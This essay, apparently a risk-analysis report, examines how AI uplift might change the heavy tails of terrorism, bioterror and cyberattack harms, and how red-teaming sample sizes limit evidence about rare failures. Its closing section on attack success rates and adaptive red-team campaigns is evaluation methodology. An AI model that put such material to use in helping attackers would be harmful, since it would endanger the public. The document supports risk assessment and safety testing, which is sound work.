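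But faster planning doesn't necessarily make the tail heavier. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch suggest that each major step of a plot might carry a small risk of detection. If AI only helps attackers complete the same steps in half the time, they face the same risks in half the time, so g and d both double and a stays the same. The weight of the tail depends on the risk of detection for each doubling of the potential toll. AI lowers that risk if it removes the steps most likely to expose a plot, such as recruiting a chemist, but not if it only speeds up reading.

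Defenders can use AI too, and attackers who use a commercial model leave a record with the company that runs it. Plans can also be checked when they become physical. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe synthetic DNA orders as a natural point for screening, because that is when a digital design becomes a molecule. But they warn that AI can design sequences unlike any known hazard, which screening based on similarity may miss. AI could therefore raise or lower d, depending on whether attackers or defenders use it better.

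The model also caps the potential toll at a limit set by the weapon, the target and the attackers' resources. An AI system that helped someone obtain a contagious pathogen instead of a bomb would raise that limit, regardless of its effect on g and d. Chan and colleagues say no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that was then validated in the laboratory, though they think the barriers are getting lower.

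Clauset, Young and Gleditsch call this a toy model, and nobody has measured g or d. An alternative explanation is that terrorists prefer crowded places and that population density is itself heavy-tailed. In that case the exponent a would depend mainly on where people gather, and AI could change it only by changing which targets terrorists choose. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found only a weak correlation, about 0.2, between an attack's severity and the population of the city where it took place. That is only modest evidence against the alternative, because even a small town can have a packed theatre. In Maillart and Sornette's account of data breaches, the tail reflects the sizes of the organisations that hold the data, so attackers' planning would likewise have little influence on the exponent.

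### When the mix of attackers changes

AI could also change the fitted exponent by changing the mix of attackers, even if the tail for each group of attackers stays the same. Suppose 80 per cent of attacks come from a group with an exponent of 1.6 and 20 per cent from a more dangerous group with an exponent of 0.9, and both tails start at ten deaths. The Hill estimator, applied to a long record of all these attacks, gives an exponent of 1.38. If the dangerous group's share doubles to 40 per cent while the total number of attacks stays the same, the estimate falls to 1.22.

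An analyst who mistook this for a real change in a single exponent would conclude from the fitted curves that attacks with at least 100,000 deaths had become 4.5 times as frequent, when their frequency had only doubled. The analyst would also underestimate the rate of such attacks, by a factor of 17 before the change and 8 after it.

The error can also make the situation look better than it is. If AI doubles the number of attacks by the less dangerous group and doesn't affect the other group, the fitted exponent rises from 1.38 to 1.47, which makes the tail look lighter even though catastrophes have not become rarer.

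Something similar happened in the terrorism data. The tail exponent a rose after the compilers began adding domestic attacks in 1998, which made the tail look much lighter, although severe attacks were about as frequent as before. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found that the average gap between attacks in the tail was 6.9 days from 1977 to 1997 and 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006, a small difference compared with the year-to-year variation.

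AI is likely to change the mix of attackers because it doesn't help them all equally. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain information and help with troubleshooting but to remain limited by their practical skills. Organised groups can combine the same information with skills and equipment they already have. Insiders can bypass some of the checks that would stop an outsider. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more. Chan and colleagues don't attach numbers to these differences, and they recommend measuring uplift separately for each kind of user. Attack records would also need to be separated by kind of attacker before anyone could tell whether the mix or the tail's exponent had changed.

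### An exponent that fell before AI assistance

Exponents can change a lot within a decade for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) studied 1,713 US breaches from January 2005 to September 2017 that each exposed more than 10,000 personal records. For breaches by outside hackers, they fitted a power law over a moving window of 50 events. The exponent a fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. The sizes of breaches caused by lost equipment, accidental disclosure or insiders showed no clear trend.

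The fall in a from 0.65 to 0.35 is large. At 0.65, about 1 in 90 hacks that expose at least 25,000 records would expose at least 25 million. At 0.35, about 1 in 11 would. If the hacks are independent, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is almost three times its standard error.

Hacks also became more frequent, and the increase was faster for larger ones. Hacks that exposed at least 10,000 records became 8 per cent more frequent each year, while those that exposed at least a million became 19 per cent more frequent. The shape of the tail appears to have changed, because under a power law with a fixed exponent, an increase in the number of hacks or a uniform increase in their size would raise the rate by the same factor throughout the tail.

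But the power law may be the wrong curve. For hacks since 2014, Wheatley and colleagues found that a lognormal and a power law with a maximum size fitted equally well, and both significantly better than a pure power law. A lognormal becomes steeper at larger sizes. If every breach grows by the same factor, the curve shifts to the right, so an analyst who keeps x_min at 25,000 records fits a flatter part of the curve and gets a lower a. The frequency of the largest breaches also rises by a larger factor than that of smaller ones. A uniform increase in size could therefore produce both findings without changing the shape of the distribution.

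A likely reason for such an increase is that large internet companies grew, giving hackers larger targets. These companies accounted for 5.7 billion of the 7.9 billion records that hackers exposed, and their median breach involved 6 million records, compared with 60,000 at other businesses. Wheatley and colleagues did not adjust for the amount of data that organisations held, so their result could reflect changes in the victims as much as changes in the attackers.

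Separating hacks from other breaches partly resolves the disagreement with Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, who saw no worsening, because Wheatley and colleagues also found no increase in the frequency of large breaches when they counted all kinds together.

A lower exponent for records also doesn't necessarily mean an equally heavy tail for financial cost. If the number of records breached has exponent a, and cost grows as that number to the power b, then cost has exponent a/b. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of b = 0.76 for moderate breaches and another of b = 0.3 from data that include larger ones. With a = 0.35, the first estimate gives a cost exponent of 0.46 and an infinite average cost, while the second gives an exponent of 1.17 and a finite average.

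The data end five years before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbot assistance can't explain the fall. A similar fall today would be weak evidence that AI had an effect unless researchers could rule out growth in the targets.

### Evidence on the number of attacks

More capable attackers do not necessarily carry out larger attacks. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) followed 910 terrorist groups between 1968 and 2008 and examined each attack in relation to how many the group had already carried out. The median gap between attacks fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by its twelfth and 21 days by its twenty-fifth. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to the number of previous attacks.

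Large, experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often. Their attacks didn't get deadlier with experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1. Larger groups' worst attacks weren't significantly deadlier either, once Clauset and Gleditsch allowed for how often the groups attacked.

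The two averages are weak evidence by themselves, because a few extreme attacks can dominate either one. The stronger evidence is that the whole distribution of severities looked much the same at every level of experience. Even so, a group that attacks more often has more chances to cause a catastrophe, so its worst attack will tend to be larger even if a stays the same.

Clauset and Gleditsch attributed the acceleration in a group's attacks to labour. Each attack takes a team time to prepare, so a group with more members can prepare more attacks in parallel. They thought that even cyberattacks would be hard to mass-produce without advances in general artificial intelligence. AI agents now do some of this work, so a group's size may limit its attacks less than it used to. If AI acts mainly as extra labour, this history suggests that it would increase the number of attacks more than their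 severity. The comparison breaks down if AI also supplies expertise that the groups never had, because that could make possible kinds of attack that extra members alone would not.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI supplies that kind of expertise. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

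So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this analysis, but it is consistent with the AI group's higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

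This is evidence about success rates. If AI made attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else, attacks of every size would become 1.4 times as frequent. Hong and colleagues did not measure how much harm a successful attacker could do, or whether the authorities would have noticed the attempt. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier in the cell culture task, which could mean a higher g in the planning-time model, but it was not significantly faster in the other tasks.

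Another limitation is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. It is therefore better evidence of what AI could do for novices then than of what it can do for them now. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, though the tasks were done on a computer. They also cite an analysis arguing that trials like this one understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many people assume.

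Expert judgement also suggests that AI is more likely to increase the frequency of catastrophic attacks than their severity. Kempkey and colleagues broke down the expected harm of catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity of a successful attack. They judged it likely that AI-assisted planning would increase the first two, but called an increase in severity only "a realistic possibility", because carrying out an attack remains physically difficult. These judgements assume that terrorists will obtain capable systems, and they cover the direction of each change but not its size.

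Cyberattacks provide the clearest sign of a recent increase. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate.

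AI may have contributed to many of the Japanese breaches, but the count doesn't separate its effect from other causes. Neither report gives the distribution of losses. If the new attacks are mostly small and carried out by less skilled people, the fitted exponent could even rise while total harm grows.

### Are the tails of AI harm getting heavier?

The insurance study *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that tails may be thickening. Its evidence consists of examples, including the Air Canada refund, the wrongful-death suits, and a Minnesota solar company that sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The study also cites Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

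The examples show that AI can now be involved in larger losses, but they can't show that a has fallen, because the study doesn't establish that each was the largest loss of its year and doesn't fit a distribution to them. Record losses also tend to grow as the number of incidents grows. The study estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, even though incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 per cent. With four times as many incidents and no change in the tail, the largest loss would typically be 2.7 times as large if a = 1.4, and 6.5 times as large if a = 0.74.

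The Mythos models are a better reason for concern because they suggest how an attacker could harm far more people in a single event, by finding a flaw in a common operating system. That would make events larger or raise the cap on their size, and it might also lower the tail exponent a. But finding a flaw during testing is evidence of capability, and the loss from an actual attack would also depend on how quickly defenders fixed the flaw.

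Databases of AI incidents can't show how AI uplift changes the tail, because they rank harms without measuring them. The collection that Giudici and colleagues analysed contained 1,498 incidents by June 2026, 567 of them in the category for malicious actors. Each incident has a severity rating from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. If each rating stood for a range of losses in dollars, analysts could use methods for binned data to estimate a tail exponent.

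There may be no events to rate for the most serious kinds of misuse. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event.

No one appears to have measured a change in a tail exponent caused by AI. The breach study measured a change, but its data came from before AI assistance became common. The laboratory trial measured AI's effect on success rates, and the reports from Britain and Japan cover the number of attacks. A lower exponent for AI-assisted attacks is therefore a hypothesis with plausible mechanisms, and any figure for how much lower it is comes from a model.

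Such a change could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose AI lowered the exponent a from 1.4 to 1.2 for terrorist attacks with at least ten deaths. If analysts knew the old exponent exactly, they would need about 144 new attacks before the difference reached two standard errors. Clauset and Woodard's record averages about 25 such attacks a year, so that would take nearly six years. But their estimate of 1.4 has a standard error of 0.1, so a difference of 0.2 could never reach two standard errors, however many new attacks occurred. By contrast, a doubling in the number of attacks would probably be visible within a year.

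## What does a heavy tail do to an estimate of expected harm?

Models of AI misuse usually produce a single figure, the expected harm per year. The modeller multiplies the number of people who would attempt an attack by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm per success. When the tail is heavy, the average harm per success is the least reliable of these numbers. An error in it can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten, even if the modeller has estimated the frequency of attacks carefully.

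### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The project comes from SaferAI, which works on AI risk management.

The model breaks each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 things attackers try to do, such as gaining access to a network or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every required step does, so the model multiplies the steps' chances of success. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and each works 80 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds 33 per cent of the time. If AI raises each step to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

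The baseline figures describe attackers who get no real help from AI. To estimate uplift, the team asked what each factor would become if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty from two security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and revised their answers after a group discussion. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with different professional backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

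A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values to get an expected annual loss. Many runs produced a distribution of these losses.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025, which was far less capable than newer models. Losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues add that the simulated experts often chose narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how the tail was estimated, not from AI's effect on attacks.

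Humans and simulated experts also disagreed most about factors with no natural upper limit. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' predictions of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

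### Uncertainty about an average

The simulation's output distribution describes how unsure the experts are about the average harm, not how harm varies from attack to attack or from year to year.

Suppose one kind of attack happens 100 times a year and costs $1 million each time, while another happens once a century and costs $10 billion. Both have an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the experts are confident of these figures, the simulation gives the same narrow range around $100 million for both. But the first kind will cost close to $100 million in most years, while the second will cost nothing in 99 years out of 100. Similarly, a 95th percentile of $300 million in the output would mean that the experts are 95 per cent sure the average is below $300 million, not that 95 per cent of years cost less than that.

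Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect damage per attack to be heavy-tailed and doubt that experts can intuitively allow for rare catastrophes when they estimate a mean. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the approach probably underestimates total risk when tails are heavy, and recommends modelling the tail separately.

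The curve they fit to each expert's damage estimates makes the problem worse. They use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value, and whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest damage is zero, the most likely is $1 million and the highest is $100 million, the mean is about $17 million. Raising the highest value to $1 billion raises the mean to $167 million. The mean therefore depends almost entirely on the highest value, which experts are least able to judge. The curve also gives no probability to damage above that value.

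### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Severity matters even more in the case Righetti (2025) modelled in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The report, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.

The model first estimates how many people could do this. It starts with about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, for example. If 20 per cent of them could make a virus and 67 per cent of those could evade the authorities, about 20,000 remain. (The report's tables label the 67 per cent as the share who would be caught, but the totals make sense only if it is the share who would not.) If 0.3 in a million of these people try in a given year, the chance of an attack by this group is about 0.6 per cent a year. Righetti repeats the calculation for people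 with science and engineering degrees and for everyone else, and assumes that one release in five grows into an epidemic.

In the AI scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory from 1 to 11 per cent, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the biologists and that easier attacks would tempt more people to try. This level of uplift is hypothetical, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant increase in novices' success when they used models from mid-2025.

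| | Baseline | With the specified uplift |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year, as reported | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The uplift therefore adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the 0.85-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, well below the 2.5 million in the table.

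This is probably because the reported deaths are medians. In each of 100,000 runs, the simulation multiplies randomly drawn factors, and the report's summary chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the results. An expected value is a mean, and the mean of results this skewed is much higher than the median. The published 90 per cent ranges are 146 to 35,000 deaths a year at baseline and 1,200 to 305,000 with the uplift. If the results are roughly lognormal, the mean is about 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year at baseline and 60,000 to 80,000 with the uplift. The uplift would then add roughly 50,000 to 70,000 expected deaths a year, at least four times the headline figure.

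The 2.5 million figure comes from natural epidemics, on which Righetti compared three studies. Marani and colleagues found that epidemics since 1600 followed a power law, and their results imply 2.2 million deaths a year while an epidemic lasts. Glennerster and colleagues adjusted that work, partly by using only modern data and excluding the possibility of a billion deaths, and got 1.5 million a year. Fan and colleagues estimated about 20 million deaths per influenza pandemic in the twentieth century. Righetti assumed that an epidemic lasts two years and settled on a range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths.

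Most of the averages Righetti compared fell between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so these very rare events account for more than half of the average. Under a lognormal with the chosen range, an epidemic that has killed a million people has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 100 million. The chance is about 1 in 13 under Corral's lognormal and Cirillo and Taleb's power law, which were both fitted to historical epidemics.

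A deliberate epidemic might be less likely than a natural one to grow that large. The forecasters Righetti consulted thought so, and Righetti suggests that a virus that could do this may be hard to design. But expected deaths depend heavily on this judgement about the tail. In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, and Righetti widens the range to between 100,000 and 100 million deaths. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 per cent, while expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

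Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar, with the specified uplift raising expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Their uncertainty grew at each stage of the calculation, with ranges spanning about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths.

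### How the cap determines the mean

A power law with a below 1 has a finite mean only if harm has a cap. Suppose the smallest loss is 1, in any unit, and no loss can exceed a cap H. The mean is then

[a / (1 − a)] × [H^(1 − a) − 1] / [1 − H^(−a)]

With a = 0.74, the exponent that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber incidents with many victims, three different caps give these results.

| Cap | Median loss | 99th percentile | Mean loss |
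|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 71 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 439 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 502 | 100 |

The typical loss is nearly the same in every row, but the mean grows fifteenfold. With the highest cap, the worst 1 per cent of losses account for 89 per cent of the mean. An analyst with a few hundred records would struggle to tell the second and third rows apart, yet the average loss in one is more than three times that in the other.

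The mean also depends on how losses above the cap are treated. The formula gives them zero probability. If they happen but stop at the cap, as when a virus runs out of people to infect, the means are 9.9, 39 and 137. With a lighter tail, the cap and the treatment of losses above it make little difference. For a = 1.4, the formula gives means of 2.9, 3.4 and 3.5 for the same three caps.

For AI misuse, the cap is usually a guess. The world's population limits deaths, but no comparable figure limits the damage from a flaw in software that most companies use. Anyone who publishes an expected loss for a harm whose tail exponent a is below 1 should state the cap next to it, because the estimate depends on the cap as much as on the exponent.

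### Why past losses usually average too little

Analysts often estimate the average harm by averaging past losses. If the true mean is finite, this method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true mean across all possible records of losses. But when losses are heavy-tailed, most records give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high.

Suppose 999 losses in every 1,000 cost $1 million each, and one costs $10 billion. The true mean is about $11 million. A record of 100 losses has a 90 per cent chance of containing no large loss. Its average is then $1 million, one eleventh of the true mean. A record with one large loss averages about $101 million, about nine times the true mean.

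Under a power law, too, the average of recorded losses usually falls below the true mean. With a tail exponent of a = 0.74 and losses capped at 1,000,000, the true mean is 100, but a typical record of 100 losses averages a little over 20. About seven in eight such records average less than the true mean. With 1,000 losses, the typical average is still about half the true mean.

More elaborate statistics can't recover the missing events from the record alone. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem", and argues that it is especially serious for advanced AI because many possible harms have never occurred. But a government that starts collecting data because of a disaster, and includes that disaster in the average, will probably overestimate the mean.

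### Alternatives to a single average

An exceedance curve shows how often to expect harm of at least a given size, which keeps frequency and severity separate. If ten losses happen each year, with a smallest loss of 1 and a = 0.74, a loss of at least 100 happens about every three years, and a loss of at least 10,000 about every 91 years. The area under the curve is the expected loss per year, so the curve contains that average and much more. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an expected value. However, the curve looks equally reliable along its whole length, although its far end may be pure extrapolation, so it needs an uncertainty band that widens with the size of the loss.

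A high quantile, such as the loss that only 1 per cent of events exceed, depends less on the cap. In the table above, it rises by only 14 per cent when the cap goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000. But it is stable because it doesn't measure how bad the worst 1 per cent of events can be. It can also behave erratically when events are rare. Righetti's model gives a 0.15 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic at baseline, so the 99th percentile of yearly deaths is zero. The uplift raises that chance to 1.05 per cent before rounding, just above 1 per cent, and the 99th percentile jumps to roughly 100,000 deaths. At 0.95 per cent, it would still have been zero.

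A stress scenario describes one disaster in detail and estimates the harm. It doesn't require a tail exponent, and it can reveal practical problems, such as a hospital system that depends on a single cloud provider. But it gives no probability, so it can't show whether a precaution is worth taking. A vivid scenario may also attract more attention than a likelier one.

The analyst can also repeat the calculation under several tail models and report the range. For Righetti's 0.85-point increase in the chance of an epidemic, an average severity of 0.4 million deaths gives 3,400 extra expected deaths a year, 4.5 million gives 38,000, and 20 million gives 170,000. (Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean for large epidemics was also about 20 million.) The highest estimate is fifty times the lowest, though only the assumed severity changes. Reporting the range shows uncertainty that a single figure would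 hide, but it may not show how plausible each model is, and readers tend to settle on the middle. The range also covers only the models the analyst thought to include.

These methods work best together. An exceedance curve drawn under several tail models, with the assumed cap marked on it, would give a regulator most of what is known. A few stress scenarios could then be used to examine the part of the curve beyond the data.

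### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Many insurers are avoiding the question of how to price rare AI disasters. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) describes an industry that is pulling back from AI. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that insurers may lack the capacity to cover large-scale harm.

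Terrorism insurance faced a similar problem after 9/11. The US government responded with a programme that shares extreme losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI.

In the 2026 terrorism scenario, attackers crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others use malware against a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies exact coordinates and specifies how long the cloud service takes to recover, and insurers estimate property damage, disability claims and other losses. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 per cent of the relevant companies respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded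 $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The insurers assume the event in the scenario happens and estimate the loss, so the exercise produces estimates of severity but not of frequency. *Dark Speculation* proposes estimating both. One team would write detailed scenarios, and an independent team of insurance underwriters would assign each a likelihood and a distribution of losses. The two teams would repeat the process regularly. Carpenter and colleagues expect the underwriters to give little weight to far-fetched stories, which would guard against panic as well as complacency.

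This would help with the problem of short records, since scenarios can include events larger than any in the data. It would not remove the dependence on judgement, because underwriters have no claims history for an AI-assisted epidemic either. The total would also leave out any disaster that nobody had imagined. And AI disasters could be global or set off further disasters, which Carpenter and colleagues see as the biggest obstacle to transferring the method. They reply that many of the losses would resemble ones that insurers already know how to estimate. A power cut costs a factory about the same whether or not the attacker used AI, so this is a good reply for cyberattacks on infrastructure. It is less convincing for a pandemic, where the main uncertainty is how many people would die.

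### What 272 experts expect

Experts can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly, as 272 of them did for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments continue their current practices. Assuming practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 above 5 per cent.

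"Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to civilisation that is hard to measure, such as the loss of democratic norms. According to the survey report, experts may have pictured different outcomes. Many small crimes could add up to $100 billion without any single disaster. The 10 per cent figure covers all these possibilities, so it is not the chance of an attack that kills a million people.

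The survey also can't give an expected harm, because its highest category has no upper limit. A 10 per cent chance of losing at least $100 billion over five years contributes at least $2 billion a year to the expected loss, but the true contribution depends on how far losses might exceed $100 billion. According to the survey, small changes in the definitions could also move individual risks across the 10 per cent threshold.

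### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

The most fundamental objection is that a probability needs a defined set of possible events. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish AI from fields such as drug safety, where regulators know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often a drug causes it. They argue that analysts can't list the relevant events for advanced AI, so the usual methods lose much of their meaning. SaferAI's models have this weakness too, because they multiply a baseline by an estimate of uplift, and the baseline is zero for a kind of attack that has never happened.

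Critics can also cite Righetti's example of two researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Even the frequency of attempts is unclear. Public sources list about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, or about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. People are also bad at telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. A company that thinks its estimate is more precise than it is could release a dangerous model because the estimated harm was slightly below some limit.

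The modellers accept much of this. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that the estimates are still useful because decisions about AI will rest on some view of the risk anyway, and a published number lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Nobody can check a company's claim that an AI model increases risk "significantly". But if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change, that is strong evidence against the model, as Murray and colleagues point out.

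This defence works well for frequent harms such as phishing, where a tenfold increase would soon be obvious, but not for the rare events that dominate a heavy tail. If the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 98.5 to 90 per cent. Researchers would need about 330 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. They can test parts of such a model sooner, including the share of novices who succeed in a laboratory, but not its estimate of deaths per epidemic.

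Comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures. Righetti's uplift makes expected deaths about seven times as high whether an epidemic kills one million people on average or 20 million, because severity cancels out of the ratio. This holds only if AI changes how often epidemics happen but not how severe they are. If AI also made the tail heavier or helped attackers find a deadlier virus, the ratio would depend on the severity estimates.

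## What can a limited red-teaming sample show about rare failures?

Any estimate of harm from AI misuse depends partly on how often a model gives attackers usable help. Developers try to measure this before release by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful outputs. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), 66 used this measure.

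A typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen thousands of times a day after release.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 independent queries and none produces a harmful output. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they can't rule out a rate just below that. At such a rate, a million similar queries would produce nearly 1,000 failures.

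The same reasoning works for any number of tests n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight public test sets. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, still allows a failure rate of up to 1 in 174. A clean result on the largest set, which has 2,100 items, lowers that limit only to 1 in 701. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes every test.

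| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Clean results are good evidence about common failures. If a model fails either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the time, 520 clean tests favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two possible rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

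Kaur also points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a model failed 1 per cent of the time, testers would expect about five failures in 520 tests. Seeing none would therefore suggest that the model is the safer kind, and seeing only one would suggest the same, though less strongly. When failures are rare, however, one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

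### Tests that are not independent

Many test sets contain variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and a test with no failures is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 51, instead of 1 in 174. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide because it was designed for variances, not for tests with no failures.

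Published figures often omit what readers need to make the correction. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response from Claude 2, but testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The figures give the share of prompts that failed at least once but omit the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users. In nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests.

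Skilled red-teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last answer, so a hundred attempts by one expert count as a single trial. That trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an expert's campaign would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the campaign fails, the result favours "safe" by 9 to 1. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, all answered safely, to favour a harmful-response rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 as strongly. But if the expert could break even an acceptably safe model 85 per cent of the time, a failed campaign would favour "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. To find the 90 per cent figure, developers must try the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that they almost never publish the result.

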